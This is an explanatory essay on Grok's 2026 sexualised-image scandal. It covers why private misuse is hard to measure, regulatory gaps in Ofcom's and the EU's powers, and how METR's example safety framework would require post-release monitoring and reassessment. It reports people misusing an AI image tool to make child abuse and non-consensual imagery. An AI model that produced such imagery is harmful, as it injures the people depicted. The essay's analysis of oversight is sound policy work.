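No sample of posts on X can measure what people make in private. On 8 January, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported that analysts had found illegal images of children that appeared to come from Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making such images with it. This is strong evidence that private misuse occurred, but it doesn't show how much. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 users' conversations with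 Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content was sexual. Its brief doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so the result can't be treated as a rate for the website or the app.

Private use also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a restriction. Suppose people make 100,000 sexualised images a day on X and 20,000 in the app. A new restriction cuts the number on X to 10,000, but some users switch to the app, where the number rises to 80,000. Outsiders would see a 90% fall, but the total would have fallen by only 25%, from 120,000 to 90,000. The victims would still be somewhat better off, because strangers would see fewer altered pictures under the victims' posts. xAI could publish both numbers from its records. Neither xAI nor X responded when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

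X can make even its public posts harder to study. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but his appeal was still pending when CCDH published its estimate of Grok's images.

### Regulators and the gap between channels

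Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and authorities in France, Britain and California opened investigations. On 8 January the European Commission extended an order for X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. These documents could show things that public posts can't, such as what xAI knew before the surge. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law.

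Britain's Ofcom could investigate Grok's account as part of X, but gaps in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in Grok's standalone service. It still obtained some changes to that service by talking to the company, SpaceXAI, which now stops people with UK internet addresses from using its image generator to view, make or share pornography.

By 14 October, Ofcom had gathered evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X responded to reports. It had not yet reached a provisional view on whether X had broken the law.

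EU law has a similar gap. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content. AI Forensics argues that X must therefore assess how features such as Grok add to these risks, but notes that the DSA doesn't cover Grok's website or app. In its risk reports, X had acknowledged that generative AI was a significant source of risk but had not named Grok.

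The Commission has been slow to reach a decision. In early December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated its Grok investigation as a test of whether regulators could enforce the law. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the DSA, but that fine followed a two-year investigation, and the breaches included deceptive blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). It was X's only fine under the act as of 3 December, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

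An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that same week. Because the ban concerns AI tools rather than platforms, it may cover the website and app that the DSA does not.

### What the EU code asks of developers

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. AI Forensics points out that the EU's AI Office can still open an investigation based on a developer's commitments. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security. AI Forensics argues that this committed the company to identifying risks from illegal content, including sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

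A developer may identify a risk without analysing it in full. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the chapter into a policy for an imaginary developer, which always analyses four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. It selects others by asking, for example, whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities and could do significant damage at scale. Three million images in 11 days would easily count as scale. But people could make such pictures with simpler tools before Grok, so xAI could argue that advanced capabilities weren't the cause.

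For the risks it selects, the developer METR describes monitors the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release. It also monitors the model's *affordances*, meaning the circumstances of its use, such as its tools and number of users. It repeats its full assessment of these risks whenever the model's configuration or affordances change materially. For its most capable models, it also does so at least every six months, with some exceptions.

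The duty to reassess after changes would have been the most useful for Grok. Adding the image-editing feature that CCDH studied looks like a material change. It launched on 29 December, according to Holyrood, on an account that posts its results in public. The July 2025 update is a harder case, because a developer can't reassess a change it hasn't noticed, and xAI apparently didn't realise that it had restored the old instructions.

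METR's developer also gives independent evaluators access to its most capable versions, including the model's reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards. It can skip this if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, another one. An evaluator who tests Grok without safeguards won't learn what its account on X would post for a stranger. For that, she needs the finished product or a sample of its replies. Public sampling provides those replies on X, but nobody can sample the app's replies this way.

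None of these duties, as METR summarises them, explicitly requires a developer to monitor every channel or report a separate result for each. A developer could hardly claim to monitor a model's effects while ignoring its own website, so a sensible reading would cover Grok's website and app as well as its account on X. It is less clear how the duties would apply to a product that another company builds on the API, or to a bank's conversations that the developer can't read. A developer that monitors all its own products could still publish a single pooled figure, which can hide a problem in a small channel.
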